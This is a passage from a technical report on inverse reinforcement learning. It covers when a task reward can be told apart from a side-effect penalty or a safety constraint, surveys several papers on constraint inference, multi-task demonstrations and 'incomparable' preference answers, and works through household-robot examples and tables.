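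The theorem also covers experts who never take some actions. If the regularisation is instead half the sum of the squared shares of time, which is also strictly convex, an expert with a reward gap of 2 and no limit always crosses the rug. An expert with any gap of at least 1 would do the same, so the learner can lower the reward for going around without changing the predicted behaviour. A unique best policy is therefore not enough for the result of Cao and colleagues, which depends on the kind of randomness they assume, under which every action has some chance of being taken.

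### Transfer to new rooms and new limits

A learner usually wants T for use in other environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that inference generalises if all the rewards it leaves feasible produce exactly the same behaviour in the new environments. They consider environments with transition probabilities close to the original ones and any possible values of the limits. For regularisations like the reward for randomness, they prove that inference generalises to all these environments if and only if every feasible reward equals the true one plus a constant.

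The experts' behavior without the limit shows why the ξΨ term must be removed. In the table, the three experts behave identically under the limit, crossing on 75% of trips, but without it they cross on 75%, 88% and 98%.

Shaping terms other than constants also have to be removed from the learned reward, because a shaping term in one environment may not be one in another. Suppose the learned reward includes an extra 9 for pushing the door from the hall to the kitchen, −1 for each step spent in the kitchen, and −10 for going back to the hall. With γ = 0.9, these additions cancel in the original environment, just as the rewards and penalties for the plant did. If someone locks the door, the robot can stay in the hall and collect 9 for every push, a discounted total of 90. Even if the door sticks only one time in ten, the learned reward overvalues each push by 0.9 on average. This example is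 original to this report.

An earlier section described shaping as harmless for a new task in the same environment. Shaping would also be harmless with the door locked if the reward depended on the room the robot actually reached. But the reward here depends only on the state and action, so the learner has in effect stored an average over the old door's outcomes.

The proof first relaxes the limits until none is active. A feasible reward then reproduces the expert's behaviour only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term for the new transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two sets of transition probabilities, both as close to the original as desired, whose only shared shaping terms are constants. A constant is harmless under any transition probabilities because it adds the same amount to every step.

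If the learner allows any reward function and there is more than one state, inference never generalises in this sense. But this standard is strict, because it counts any change in the expert's probabilities as a failure, even one that loses almost no reward.

Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations in a second room can remove the shaping, but they don't remove the ξΨ term if the limit is active in both rooms. The true task reward plus a small multiple of Ψ then still fits the behaviour in both rooms, because the weight on the limit in each room can rise to compensate. If the limit is active in only one room, the multiple can be determined from demonstrations in the other room, unless Ψ is a shaping term there. These two claims are original to this report and follow directly from the description of the feasible set.

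### Features that make the task reward recoverable

The learner can also rule out the unwanted terms by assuming that T is a weighted sum of task features. The basic rank condition compared the task features Φ with the side-effect features Ψ. For a constrained expert, the comparison has to include shaping too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour form a matrix Ξ with one column for the potential of each state and one for each safety cost, and prove that the learner recovers T exactly if

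rank[Φ Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The condition means that no allowed task reward, except zero, can be a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. The task reward is then determined exactly, including any added constant, because non-zero constants are shaping terms and so can't be allowed task rewards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it treats every limit as active and ignores that the weights can't be negative.

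With two actions in one state, every non-zero task feature fails because shaping terms and the safety cost can together produce any pair of rewards. The only shaping terms are constants, which are multiples of (1, 1), and the safety cost is (0, 1).

A third action makes recovery possible. (The rest of this example is original to this report.) Suppose the mover can go through the hall, up the stairs or across the rug, and only the rug has a safety cost. In that order, the columns of Ξ are (1, 1, 1) for shaping and (0, 0, 1) for the cost, so its rank is 2. Consider two possible task features:

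| Task feature Φ | Assumption about the task | rank[Φ Ξ] | Rank required |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | The hall and the rug are equally good routes | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | The hall and the stairs are equally good routes | 2 | 3 |

We can recover both the task reward and the weight on the safety limit from how often the mover takes each route. Suppose the stairs are worth 1, the other routes are worth 0, and the mover may cross the rug on at most 10% of trips. The mover uses the hall on 24% of trips, the stairs on 66% and the rug on 10%. The hall and the stairs have no safety cost, so ln(66/24) ≈ 1 gives the value of the stairs. The hall and the rug have the same task reward, so ln(24/10) ≈ 0.88 gives the weight on the limit.

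The second feature fails because (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1). Suppose the mover takes the hall on 45% of trips, the stairs on 45% and the rug on 10%. If w is the value of the two safe routes relative to the rug, the learner can find only the sum w + ξ = ln(45/10) ≈ 1.50. With w = 1.50 and ξ = 0, the mover avoids the rug because it is a poor route. With w = −2 and ξ = 3.50, the mover would much rather cross the rug but is held back by the limit. If the firm lifted the limit, the mover would cross the rug on 10% of trips in the first case and 79% in the second.

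The designer must know the transition probabilities and the safety costs to use this test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that the expert behaves optimally.

### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in a simulated grid with 36 cells. The agent can move in four directions, and 10% of its moves end in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have none. The expert may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

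They compared two sets of task features. The smaller set has a weight for each of the 20 cells on the grid's boundary and passes the rank test. The larger set has a weight for every cell and fails it. For each set, they inferred the reward twice, once accounting for the limits and once ignoring them. The learner had the expert's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error.

The table shows how much the behaviour produced by each learned reward differed from the expert's. The measure is the sum of the absolute differences in the share of time spent on each state-action pair, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the last column, both the expert and the learner act without limits.

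| Inference | Cells with a weight | Original limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the limits | 20 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| With the limits | 36 | under 0.00001 | 0.021 |
| Without the limits | 20 | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Without the limits | 36 | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

Only the method that passed the rank test and used the limits recovered the reward almost perfectly. With 36 weights, knowing the limits was enough to match the expert under the original rules but not after the rules changed. It failed after the change because each safety cost is 1 on some cells and 0 elsewhere, so a learner with a weight for every cell can reproduce that cost exactly as a task reward. An error of 0.021 is small, but the theory doesn't guarantee a small error, because rewards that place an enormous value on the restricted areas also fit the data. The result depends on which reward the algorithm returns.

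The learner that didn't account for the limits made much larger errors once they were removed. An error of 0.28 means that it spent 14% of its time differently from the expert. It had treated the effect of the limits as the expert's dislike of the restricted areas, so it kept avoiding those areas when it no longer had to.

The two rows without the limits show that a penalty can replace a constraint only if the learner's weights can represent it. With 36 weights, the learner can subtract a penalty from the restricted cells, so in theory it can match the expert under the original limits. Incomplete convergence might explain the remaining error of 0.0093. With 20 weights, it can't represent the penalty, and its error was about ten times as large.

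This conflict arises whenever a limit changes the expert's behaviour. No set of features can then both satisfy the rank condition and let ordinary inference represent the limit as a penalty. To match a constrained expert without using the limit, the allowed rewards must include T − ξ*Ψ, up to shaping. They must also include T, so the task features can produce the difference between the two rewards, which is a combination of safety costs and shaping terms. The rank condition forbids this unless ξ*Ψ is itself a shaping term, in which case the limit has no influence. This argument is original to this report.

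With a finite number of demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee about behaviour. If the task features lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of their weights add up to at most 1, then

N = (32/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

sufficiently long demonstrations are enough for the learned behaviour to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, where d is the number of features. For 36 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 23,000. This doesn't mean that the learner has found the right reward, since the guarantee also holds for features that fail the rank test.

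A further experiment used 10 to 10,000 demonstrations and gave every cell its own weight. The learned policy approached the expert's when the learner used the limits. The learned rewards were much more accurate when the algorithm restricted the sum of the weights' absolute values than when it restricted the sum of their squares. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the fact that the first restriction tends to set most weights to zero, an assumption that suits this grid because its true reward has only two non-zero cells.

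### Learning an unknown limit by ordinary inference

Sometimes the designer knows the task but not the safety rules. The human operators of a power network, for example, may follow safety practices that nobody has written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer such rules from the operators' behaviour. Earlier methods used three nested searches: one for the cost function c, one for its weight λ, and one for the best policy given both.

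*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the search for the weight is often unnecessary. The policy depends on the cost function c and its weight λ only through their product. If every non-negative multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, the learner can include the weight in the cost and search for c alone, using the reward r − c, where r is the known task reward. The paper proves that the problems with and without a separate weight have the same optimal value. When the rewards and costs are all weighted sums of the same features, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the constrained problem if it searches over rewards from which r has been subtracted.

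Hugessen and colleagues compared ordinary inference with a method that Malik and colleagues introduced in 2021, which solves the constrained problem explicitly. They used five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track, and measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Averaged over the robots, the basic version of ordinary inference violated the rules less often by most statistics. A version with three practical changes also earned significantly more reward. Because results varied widely between runs and the two methods used different algorithms to train the policy, Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that ordinary inference is better in every case.

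This success depends on knowing the task reward, r. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about the method, describes inferring constraints under a known reward as potentially easier than inferring a reward. Ordinary reward inference finds a summed reward that explains the behaviour, and the learner subtracts r to get the penalty. The method doesn't separate the task reward from the penalty when both are unknown, and any error in r carries over into the penalty.

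The calculations from here to the end of the section are original to this report. In the two-action example, the expert's behaviour gives a gap of 1.10. If the designer correctly states that crossing is worth 2 more than going around, the learner infers a penalty of 0.90. If the designer states 3, the learner infers a penalty of 1.90, and the demonstrations provide no evidence against it. If the designer states 0.5, the inferred penalty is −0.60, which is a bonus for crossing the rug. A learner that assumes harm is never good could detect this last error, but not the overestimate of 3.

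One of the practical changes also assumes that everything the expert did is safe, so it pushes the learned cost of that behaviour towards zero. This is reasonable when the rule is a ban, such as never entering part of a track, but misleading when the rule limits how often something may happen. For example, the mover crosses the rug on three quarters of trips, so the method would push the cost of crossing towards zero.

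Even a correctly inferred penalty may not carry over to a new task. Hugessen and colleagues say that a designer can transfer the learned cost as a constraint but must calculate a new weight for it. Suppose instead that the designer keeps the penalty of 0.90 and changes the task, so that the value of the short cut changes:

| Reward gap in the new task | Crossings with a penalty of 0.90 | Crossings with a limit of 75% |
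|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 89% | 75% |

The fixed penalty is too strict when the shortcut is worth little and too lenient when it is worth a lot. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in general. Learning a reward correction takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but the correction may fail to keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem.

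To transfer the rule as a constraint, the learner also needs to know the limit. If the limit is active, it equals the expert's rate of crossing. But when the learner knows neither the task reward nor the limit, it can't tell whether the limit is active. A mover who crosses the rug on 75% of trips may be obeying a limit of 75%, or may have no limit and a reward gap of 1.10.

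## Several tasks that share one side-effect penalty

An owner who wants the robot to spare the rug during deliveries probably wants the same during every other job. If the side-effect penalty S stays fixed while the task changes, a learner might be able to recover it from what all the jobs have in common. Whether this works depends mainly on what information the learner already has about the tasks.

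### Scores from jobs with unknown rewards

The derivations in this subsection and the next are original to this report. Suppose the owner gives an exact score for every action in every state, separately for each task k:

f_k = T_k + S.

If the learner knows none of the task rewards, more tasks alone do not let it separate them from S. Adding the same function h to every T_k and subtracting it from S, as in the first section, still leaves every score unchanged. In a room with 100 combinations of state and action, K tasks give 100K equations for 100(K + 1) unknowns, so there are always 100 more unknowns than equations.

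Suppose a robot drags a chair across the rug. The owner scores this −1 when the robot is tidying up and +2 when it is setting the table. The task reward is therefore 3 higher for setting the table, but the shared side-effect penalty S could be −2, with task rewards of 1 and 4, or 0, with task rewards of −1 and 2. If the owner also scores the action −2 when the robot has no task, that score includes no task reward, so S is −2 and the task rewards are 1 and 4.

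Even without such an episode, the learner can plan for some new jobs. If the new task reward is a weighted average of the old ones, the same weighted average of the old scores gives the new sum, because h cancels. For example, if the new task reward is the simple average of the rewards for tidying and setting the table, dragging the chair scores 0.5 whatever S is. But if the owner states the new task reward directly, and it assigns 1 to dragging the chair, the total is −1 or +1 depending on S.

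Assumptions about the sign of T_k make extra tasks more useful. If the action never hinders a task, every T_k is at least zero, so S can't exceed the lowest score. Each new task may lower this upper bound, and a task that the action neither helps nor hinders makes it equal to S.

### Other anchors

An episode without a task is one kind of anchor. The table lists others, with the assumption that each requires.

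| Anchor | How the learner finds S | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No task | Read it from the score | The owner minds damage equally when it serves no purpose |
| A task with a known reward | Subtract the reward from the score | The stated reward is complete and in the owner's units |
| A task that doesn't involve the action | Take the lowest score across tasks | The action never hinders a task, and at least one task is indifferent to it |
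| Two opposite tasks | Average the two scores | Whatever helps one job hinders the other equally |
| Many varied tasks | Average all the scores | Task rewards cancel out for every action |
| The same task with the rug rolled up | Subtract the new score from the old one | Removing the rug changes nothing about the task |

Inferring the penalty from the episode without a task could make it too severe, because an owner may also dislike a robot that moves furniture for no reason. Averaging the scores across tasks has the opposite problem. The chair's two scores average 0.5, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, because dragging the chair helps with both jobs. Averaging would also understate the damage from other actions that help with most jobs, such as opening doors.

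Knowing the task rewards but not how much the owner cares about them leaves one free number in a single task, as the box-pushing example showed. A second task usually removes it. If the scores are a₁T₁ + S and a₂T₂ + S, any change to the weights that leaves the scores unchanged must satisfy

(a₁ − a₁′) T₁ = (a₂ − a₂′) T₂,

which forces both weights to stay the same unless T₁ is a multiple of T₂. Two deliveries that both cost 1 per move fail this test. A delivery and a job that rewards quietness would normally pass.

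### Known task rewards and one unknown shared reward

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person's total reward in each task as R + θ, where R is the reward for that task and θ is the same across tasks. In every task, the learner knows R and the environment but not θ. In the paper's example, R rewards a car for parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

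The learner proposes a policy for each new task. If the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing. As in the approval problem, the person gives a yes-or-no verdict that depends only on the sum R + θ, but here the learner also gets a demonstration after each "no".

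How quickly the learner learns θ depends on who chooses the tasks. Suppose first that the learner can choose anything, including the layout of the world. Amin and colleagues construct a world where the person starts in a random state and can either stay there forever or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The learner offers a task reward for staying. If the person leaves, the offer was too small to offset θ in that state.

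For example (with numbers original to this report), suppose θ is −0.6 for standing on the rug, and the learner knows only that it is between −1 and 1. The person leaves when offered 0 or 0.5 and stays when offered 0.75 or 0.625, so θ is between −0.625 and −0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, and seven are enough to estimate θ to within 0.01. The learner can make a different offer in every state at once, so the number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε) but not with the number of states.

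Knowing R also lets the learner determine the scale of the reward it is inferring. Amin and Singh's earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), let the learner choose environments but gave it no task rewards, so it could recover the reward only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. With known task rewards of any size, only the constant remains unknown.

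A household robot can't redesign the house, and its owner chooses the jobs. For this case, Amin and colleagues assume the worst, an adversary who picks each task after seeing how the learner behaves. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible values of θ and acts as if the centre were correct. When the person demonstrates a better policy, the true θ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown numbers in θ, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))), and values very close to the true θ always survive. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

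2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

A room with 25 states has d = 24 because the reference state is fixed at zero. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6,300 mistakes, each of which shrinks the ellipsoid by at least 2%. This bound is for the worst case, in which any algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary can ask about one state at a time and set the task reward so that staying and leaving look equally good, so the learner has to guess.

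The bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the robot ever finds θ. If the owner sets the same task every day, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ once no possible task could cause another mistake, but the robot can't make this happen when others choose the tasks.

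In another setting, the house is fixed and the learner chooses only the task rewards. The learner can then recover θ if the available policies differ enough in how they divide their time among the states. If every policy spends the same share of its time on the rug, the learner cannot find out what the owner thinks of the rug, whatever task rewards it chooses. The robot needs this information only if someone moves the furniture.

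A further difficulty is that θ contains everything the tasks share. Amin and colleagues include health, financial well-being, and moral and legal principles in it. If the owner is always in a hurry but no task reward mentions time, impatience becomes part of θ alongside the dislike of dirt. This is the shift by h again, with h equal to the omission common to all the task rewards. Omissions that differ between tasks are easier to notice, because eventually no single θ may fit all the demonstrations. (These two observations are original to this report.)

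### A shared limit

The people in the previous design trade damage against task reward at a fixed rate. An expert who obeys a safety limit doesn't, and this difference matters more with several tasks. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that sometimes no single added penalty can explain the behavior of two experts who share a limit, even if the learner knows both task rewards.

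The mover from the previous section, who may cross the rug on at most 75% of trips, gives a simple example. Without a reward for randomness, a short cut worth 1 had a matching penalty of 1 per crossing. If the short cut is worth 2 in another job, the mover still crosses on 75% of trips but the matching penalty is 2, so no single penalty fits both jobs. (The second job is original to this report.)

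In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a shared constraint whose weight can differ between tasks. The learner is given each expert's task reward. It starts with a candidate constraint and finds, for each task, the best policy that obeys it. It then changes the constraint to penalise whatever these policies do more often than the experts, and repeats the process. If an expert passed up a large reward, the learner attributes this to the constraint.

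With one task, the method tends to forbid too much. If an expert only fetches coffee and never enters the bedroom, a constraint that bans the bedroom fits that behavior. Observing an expert do a task in the bedroom shows that the ban is wrong.

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition under which the experts determine the constraint up to scale. The share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action makes it a point in a space with one dimension per combination. A limit on the total safety cost divides this space with a flat boundary. To locate the boundary, the learner needs as many experts as there are dimensions, all on the boundary and none a mixture of the others. An expert is on the boundary only if the limit stops it from earning more reward. In a room with 100 combinations, the learner needs 100 such experts.

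Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong, because they require optimal experts in a large and diverse set of tasks. They also consider identification too ambitious, because it requires knowing the penalty for behaviour that no future task would encourage.

The requirement and the conclusion both need adjusting for discounted problems like those in the earlier sections. (This point is original to this report.) A shaping term with zero potential at the start leaves every policy's total cost unchanged, so no number of experts can rule it out, and the cost function is never unique. However, the rules for moving between states restrict how a policy can divide its time. With 25 states and 4 actions, only 75 of the 100 shares can vary independently, so 75 suitable experts are enough to determine which policies the limit allows, which is all a robot needs to know about the limit for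 new tasks in the same room.

Kim and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that may be more useful. If training tasks and future tasks come from the same distribution, a learner trained on enough tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts and get nearly as much reward, on average over future tasks. The number of training tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still do serious damage in a rare task.

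Their first experiments used a simulated four-legged robot and one task at a time. In one, the robot had to stay on one side of a diagonal line, and in the other it had to keep its speed below 0.75. The learner knew which measurement the rule used and had to find the threshold or slope. For comparison, Kim and colleagues adapted an earlier method by Chou and colleagues, replacing a search over individual runs that was infeasible for such long tasks. The results are averages over three runs:

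| Rule | Method | Error in the rule | Reward relative to the expert | Violation relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Adapted earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Adapted earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

Recovery was near-perfect in large part because the choice of rules was restricted. When the experts giving demonstrations made random errors, the method no longer found the exact rule, but its policy still earned more reward than the expert and was as safe.

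The multi-task experiment put the robot in a maze with walls that it could walk through at a penalty of 1 per step. A neural network had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations for ten goals, each with two starting points. When trained on one goal, the network inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them, by averaging or by taking the maximum, also failed. Training one network on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and constraint violations.

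Ten tasks are far fewer than the geometric condition would require for this maze, so the condition doesn't explain the success. The network probably benefited from treating nearby positions alike. The comparison shows that the learner has to use the tasks jointly. A corridor that only one expert used looks forbidden in the other nine constraints, so it still looks forbidden after averaging, even though one expert had a reason to go there.

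### Staying safe without finding the rule

A learner that knows neither the task rewards nor the constraints can still find policies that are certain to be safe. Lindner and colleagues assume that all demonstrators obey the same unknown constraints, whatever their task rewards. They describe each demonstration by its expected discounted totals of a set of features, and assume that each safety cost is a weighted sum of those features.

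A mixture of safe policies is then also safe. Suppose one demonstrator crosses the rug twice a day and makes no noise, while another makes 10 minutes of noise a day and never crosses. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose which one to imitate averages one crossing and 5 minutes of noise a day. Both demonstrators stay within the limits, so their average does too, whatever the limits are. In general, the safe set includes every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals.

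The learner can't safely go further. A policy with 1.5 crossings and 6 minutes of noise is fine if the limits are 2 crossings and 10 minutes. But the owner might count 5 minutes of noise as one crossing and allow a combined total of 2, in which case all three demonstrators comply and this policy, with a total of 2.7, does not. Lindner and colleagues prove that this always happens outside the safe set. For any policy there, some limits and task rewards would make all the demonstrators optimal and the policy unsafe. (The example is original to this report.)

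The CoCoRL algorithm treats the edges of the safe set as constraints and finds the best policy within them for a new task with a known reward. These constraints need not resemble the owner's real limits or match them in number, so the algorithm never recovers S. Its constraints don't show how bad a forbidden action is, or whether the demonstrators avoided it because it was harmful or because they had no use for it.

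Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer with a proof that the learner's gap to the best safe policy eventually disappears if the demonstrators are optimal and every task reward, old or new, is a weighted sum of the features and comes from the same distribution. Their bound depends on the number of corners of the true safe set, and this number can grow very quickly with the number of features. For 20 corners and a 5% chance of falling short, the bound is about 2,400 demonstrations.

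They compared CoCoRL with three methods based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning:

- inferring a reward from each demonstration and averaging them,
- fitting a separate reward for each demonstration plus a shared penalty, and
- fitting only the shared penalty, with the task rewards known.

The first relies on task rewards cancelling out, as the averaging anchor above does. The second has to fit the model T_k + S without knowing any T_k or S.

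In 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how much the agent could visit 10 of the cells, CoCoRL was always safe, and its reward approached the best that a safe policy could achieve as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the other three methods learned safe policies. The third method's failure suggests that ambiguity between the task rewards and the penalty was not the only problem. The demonstrators had obeyed limits, and a shared penalty may be unable to represent limits.

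Lindner and colleagues also tested a baseline that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new task. In the grids, it matched CoCoRL as long as the environment stayed the same, which supports part of the objection by Kim and colleagues. When the agent's moves changed from random a fifth of the time to fully reliable, the stored policies became unsafe, while CoCoRL's stayed safe.

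The last test was a simulated road junction. The learner saw cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight on, or saw cautious traffic and then had to handle aggressive traffic. CoCoRL remained safe in both cases and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the planner sometimes found no policy in the safe set, so the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward. The methods based on inferred rewards mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. These violations were much more common on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

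### Several experts with the same reward

A designer can also get more information by keeping the reward the same and changing the environment. Cao and colleagues showed that an expert's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can reveal the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this result into a test designers can run.

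Each expert's action probabilities determine the reward except for the unknown future value of each state. With two experts in a room with 25 states and 4 actions, there are 50 such values. Both experts have the same reward, so the two expressions for it must agree for all 100 combinations of state and action. Let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The test stacks the blocks

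[I − γ₁P₁(a)  I − γ₂P₂(a)]

for all the actions and computes the rank of the result. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknown values, which here means 49. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. A grid with 100 states also passed when the two experts differed only in how often their moves went astray, or only in their discount factors.

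Some rewards fail the test with any number of experts. If the experts can't affect part of the state, such as the weather, the learner can't rule out a bonus for every rainy day. Rolland and colleagues found that this ambiguity is often harmless. In a grid with wind, the reward was still ambiguous after four experts, and adding more didn't help, but every reward that fitted the four gave the right policy for new patterns of wind.

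As Cao and colleagues put it, a second environment separates immediate reward from future reward. It does not separate T from S, because both experts still act on T + S, so the shift by h remains possible. Amin and Singh regard differences between rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. That is reasonable for a single reward, but not for two parts that the robot will use separately.

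Varying the environment can nevertheless supply the scores that the derivation at the start of this section took for granted. Suppose an expert performs each of several tasks in two suitable environments. The learner then knows every T_k + S up to a constant, and one task with a known reward gives S up to a constant as well. (This combination is original to this report.)

The other route is to give the two parts separate features, as in the rug example. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons outside its control. With two experts and no restriction on the reward, the rank was 552, below the 799 that the test required. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and money spent on investment. The learner recovered the weights exactly, as +1, +1 and −1 respectively. It found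 the benefit of sales and the cost of investment separately, even though the firm's behaviour depends only on the total.

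## Comparisons that allow the answer "neither is better"

When a person compares two deliveries, one may be faster and the other cleaner, and the person may not want to call either better. Designers often discard these answers. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), for example, a language model compares fragments of traffic control, and the training data exclude every pair for which the model has no confident preference. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) keeps these answers and treats them as evidence that two objectives conflict. They give the learner information that an approval signal lacks, because they don't depend only on T + S.

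### Four possible answers

The evaluator sees two runs and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Let ΔT be the first run's total task reward minus the second's, and let ΔS be the same difference for the side-effect penalty. Each answer has a score. With two objectives, the scores are

- (ΔT + ΔS)/2 for "the first is better",
- −(ΔT + ΔS)/2 for "the second is better",
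- a for "equal", and
- κ|ΔT − ΔS|/√2 + b for "incomparable".

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The constants a and b describe how readily the person gives the last two answers in general, and κ describes how strongly disagreement between the objectives raises the chance of "incomparable". (The paper writes κ as γ, but here γ is the discount factor.) If the last two answers never occur, the formula reduces to the usual model of comparisons with mistakes.

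Suppose an owner values each step of progress at 1 and each step on the rug at −1, with a = 1, b = 0 and κ = 1/2. The probabilities in this table are original to this report:

| First run compared with the second | ΔT, ΔS | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 more steps of progress, 4 more on the rug | 4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
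| 4 more steps of progress | 4, 0 | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| 4 more steps of progress, 4 fewer on the rug | 4, 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

In the first two rows, ΔT + ΔS is zero, so an owner who had to pick one of the runs would choose at random in both cases. The learner couldn't tell the two cases apart from those choices, but it can when the owner has four answers to choose from.

The third row shows a weakness of the formula. The first run is better for the task and no worse for the rug, but the owner answers "incomparable" 29% of the time. This happens because the formula measures how much ΔT and ΔS differ in size, even if neither favours the second run. Drago and colleagues prove that if κ is below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, a clear preference is always more likely than "incomparable" when one run is at least as good on both counts and better on one. For more than three objectives, no value of κ meets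 both this requirement and their other requirements.

### What the answers reveal

With unlimited answers for a pair of runs, the learner knows all four probabilities and can solve for two quantities:

ln(P_first / P_second) = ΔT + ΔS,

ln(P_incomparable / √(P_first P_second)) = κ|ΔT − ΔS|/√2 + b.

Ordinary comparisons also reveal the first, the summed difference, but not the second. If the learner knew κ and b, it could work out the values of ΔT and ΔS, but not which is which. In the second row of the table, the sum is 0 and the absolute difference is 8, so one part changed by +4 and the other by −4.

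Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of k known features, and their identification theorem places two conditions on the comparisons. The first concerns the observed differences x between the features of two runs. The matrices xxᵀ, which contain the products of all pairs of entries of x, must span all symmetric k × k matrices. This requires at least k(k + 1)/2 different values of x, whereas ordinary comparisons require only k. With 25 features, the minimum rises from 25 to 325.

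The rug example shows why the extra comparisons matter. (The derivations from here to the end of the discussion of exclusion restrictions are original to this report, apart from the theorem.) Each part has a pair of weights, the first for progress and the second for contact with the rug. The true weights are (1, 0) for T and (0, −1) for S. If the learner compares only runs that differ in progress alone or in rug contact alone, it can determine that one part gives progress a weight of 1 and the other gives it 0, and that one part gives rug contact a weight of −1 and the other gives it 0. It can't determine whether both non-zero weights belong to the same part. The comparisons therefore also fit T = (1, −1) and S = (0, 0), where every complaint is about the task.

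A comparison in which one run has an extra step of progress and an extra step on the rug distinguishes the true weights from the task-only explanation. Under the true weights, ΔT is 1 and ΔS is −1, so the two parts disagree by 2. Under the task-only explanation, both differences are 0, so the parts don't disagree.

The second requirement is that the comparisons include some feature difference x and a multiple tx, where t is neither 1 nor −1. For example, doubling the difference doubles the disagreement but leaves b the same, so the learner can distinguish a person who is torn from one who often answers "incomparable" regardless of which runs are compared. A pair of runs with identical features would also work, because the disagreement is then zero and only b remains.

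### A scale that the data do not determine

Even with all these comparisons, the learner can't determine κ, because doubling κ and halving the disagreement leaves every probability unchanged. An owner who is slightly torn and very willing to say so gives the same answers as one who is badly torn and reluctant to say so.

The learner therefore has to assume a value κ₀. Let c = κ/κ₀. The theorem of Drago and colleagues implies that, with two objectives, the learner recovers

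T′ = (T + S)/2 + c(T − S)/2,

S′ = (T + S)/2 − c(T − S)/2,

or the same two functions with their labels swapped. The sum is always correct. In the first section, any function h could move between T and S. Here, apart from the swap, h must be a multiple of T − S, so one unknown number remains.

Suppose the learner assumes a κ₀ twice as large as the true value, so that c is 1/2 and it sees only half of the real disagreement. In the rug example, (T + S)/2 is (0.5, −0.5) and (T − S)/2 is (0.5, 0.5). Halving the second and then adding it to or subtracting it from the first gives the top row of this table:

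| Assumed κ₀ | Learned task weights | Learned side-effect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the true value | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.25, −0.75) |
| Correct | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Half the true value | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

When κ₀ is too large, the learned task reward and the learned penalty each contain a quarter of the other. Touching the rug then lowers the task reward, and pushing the box reduces the penalty. When κ₀ is too small, the errors are reversed, so touching the rug raises the task reward and making progress increases the penalty.

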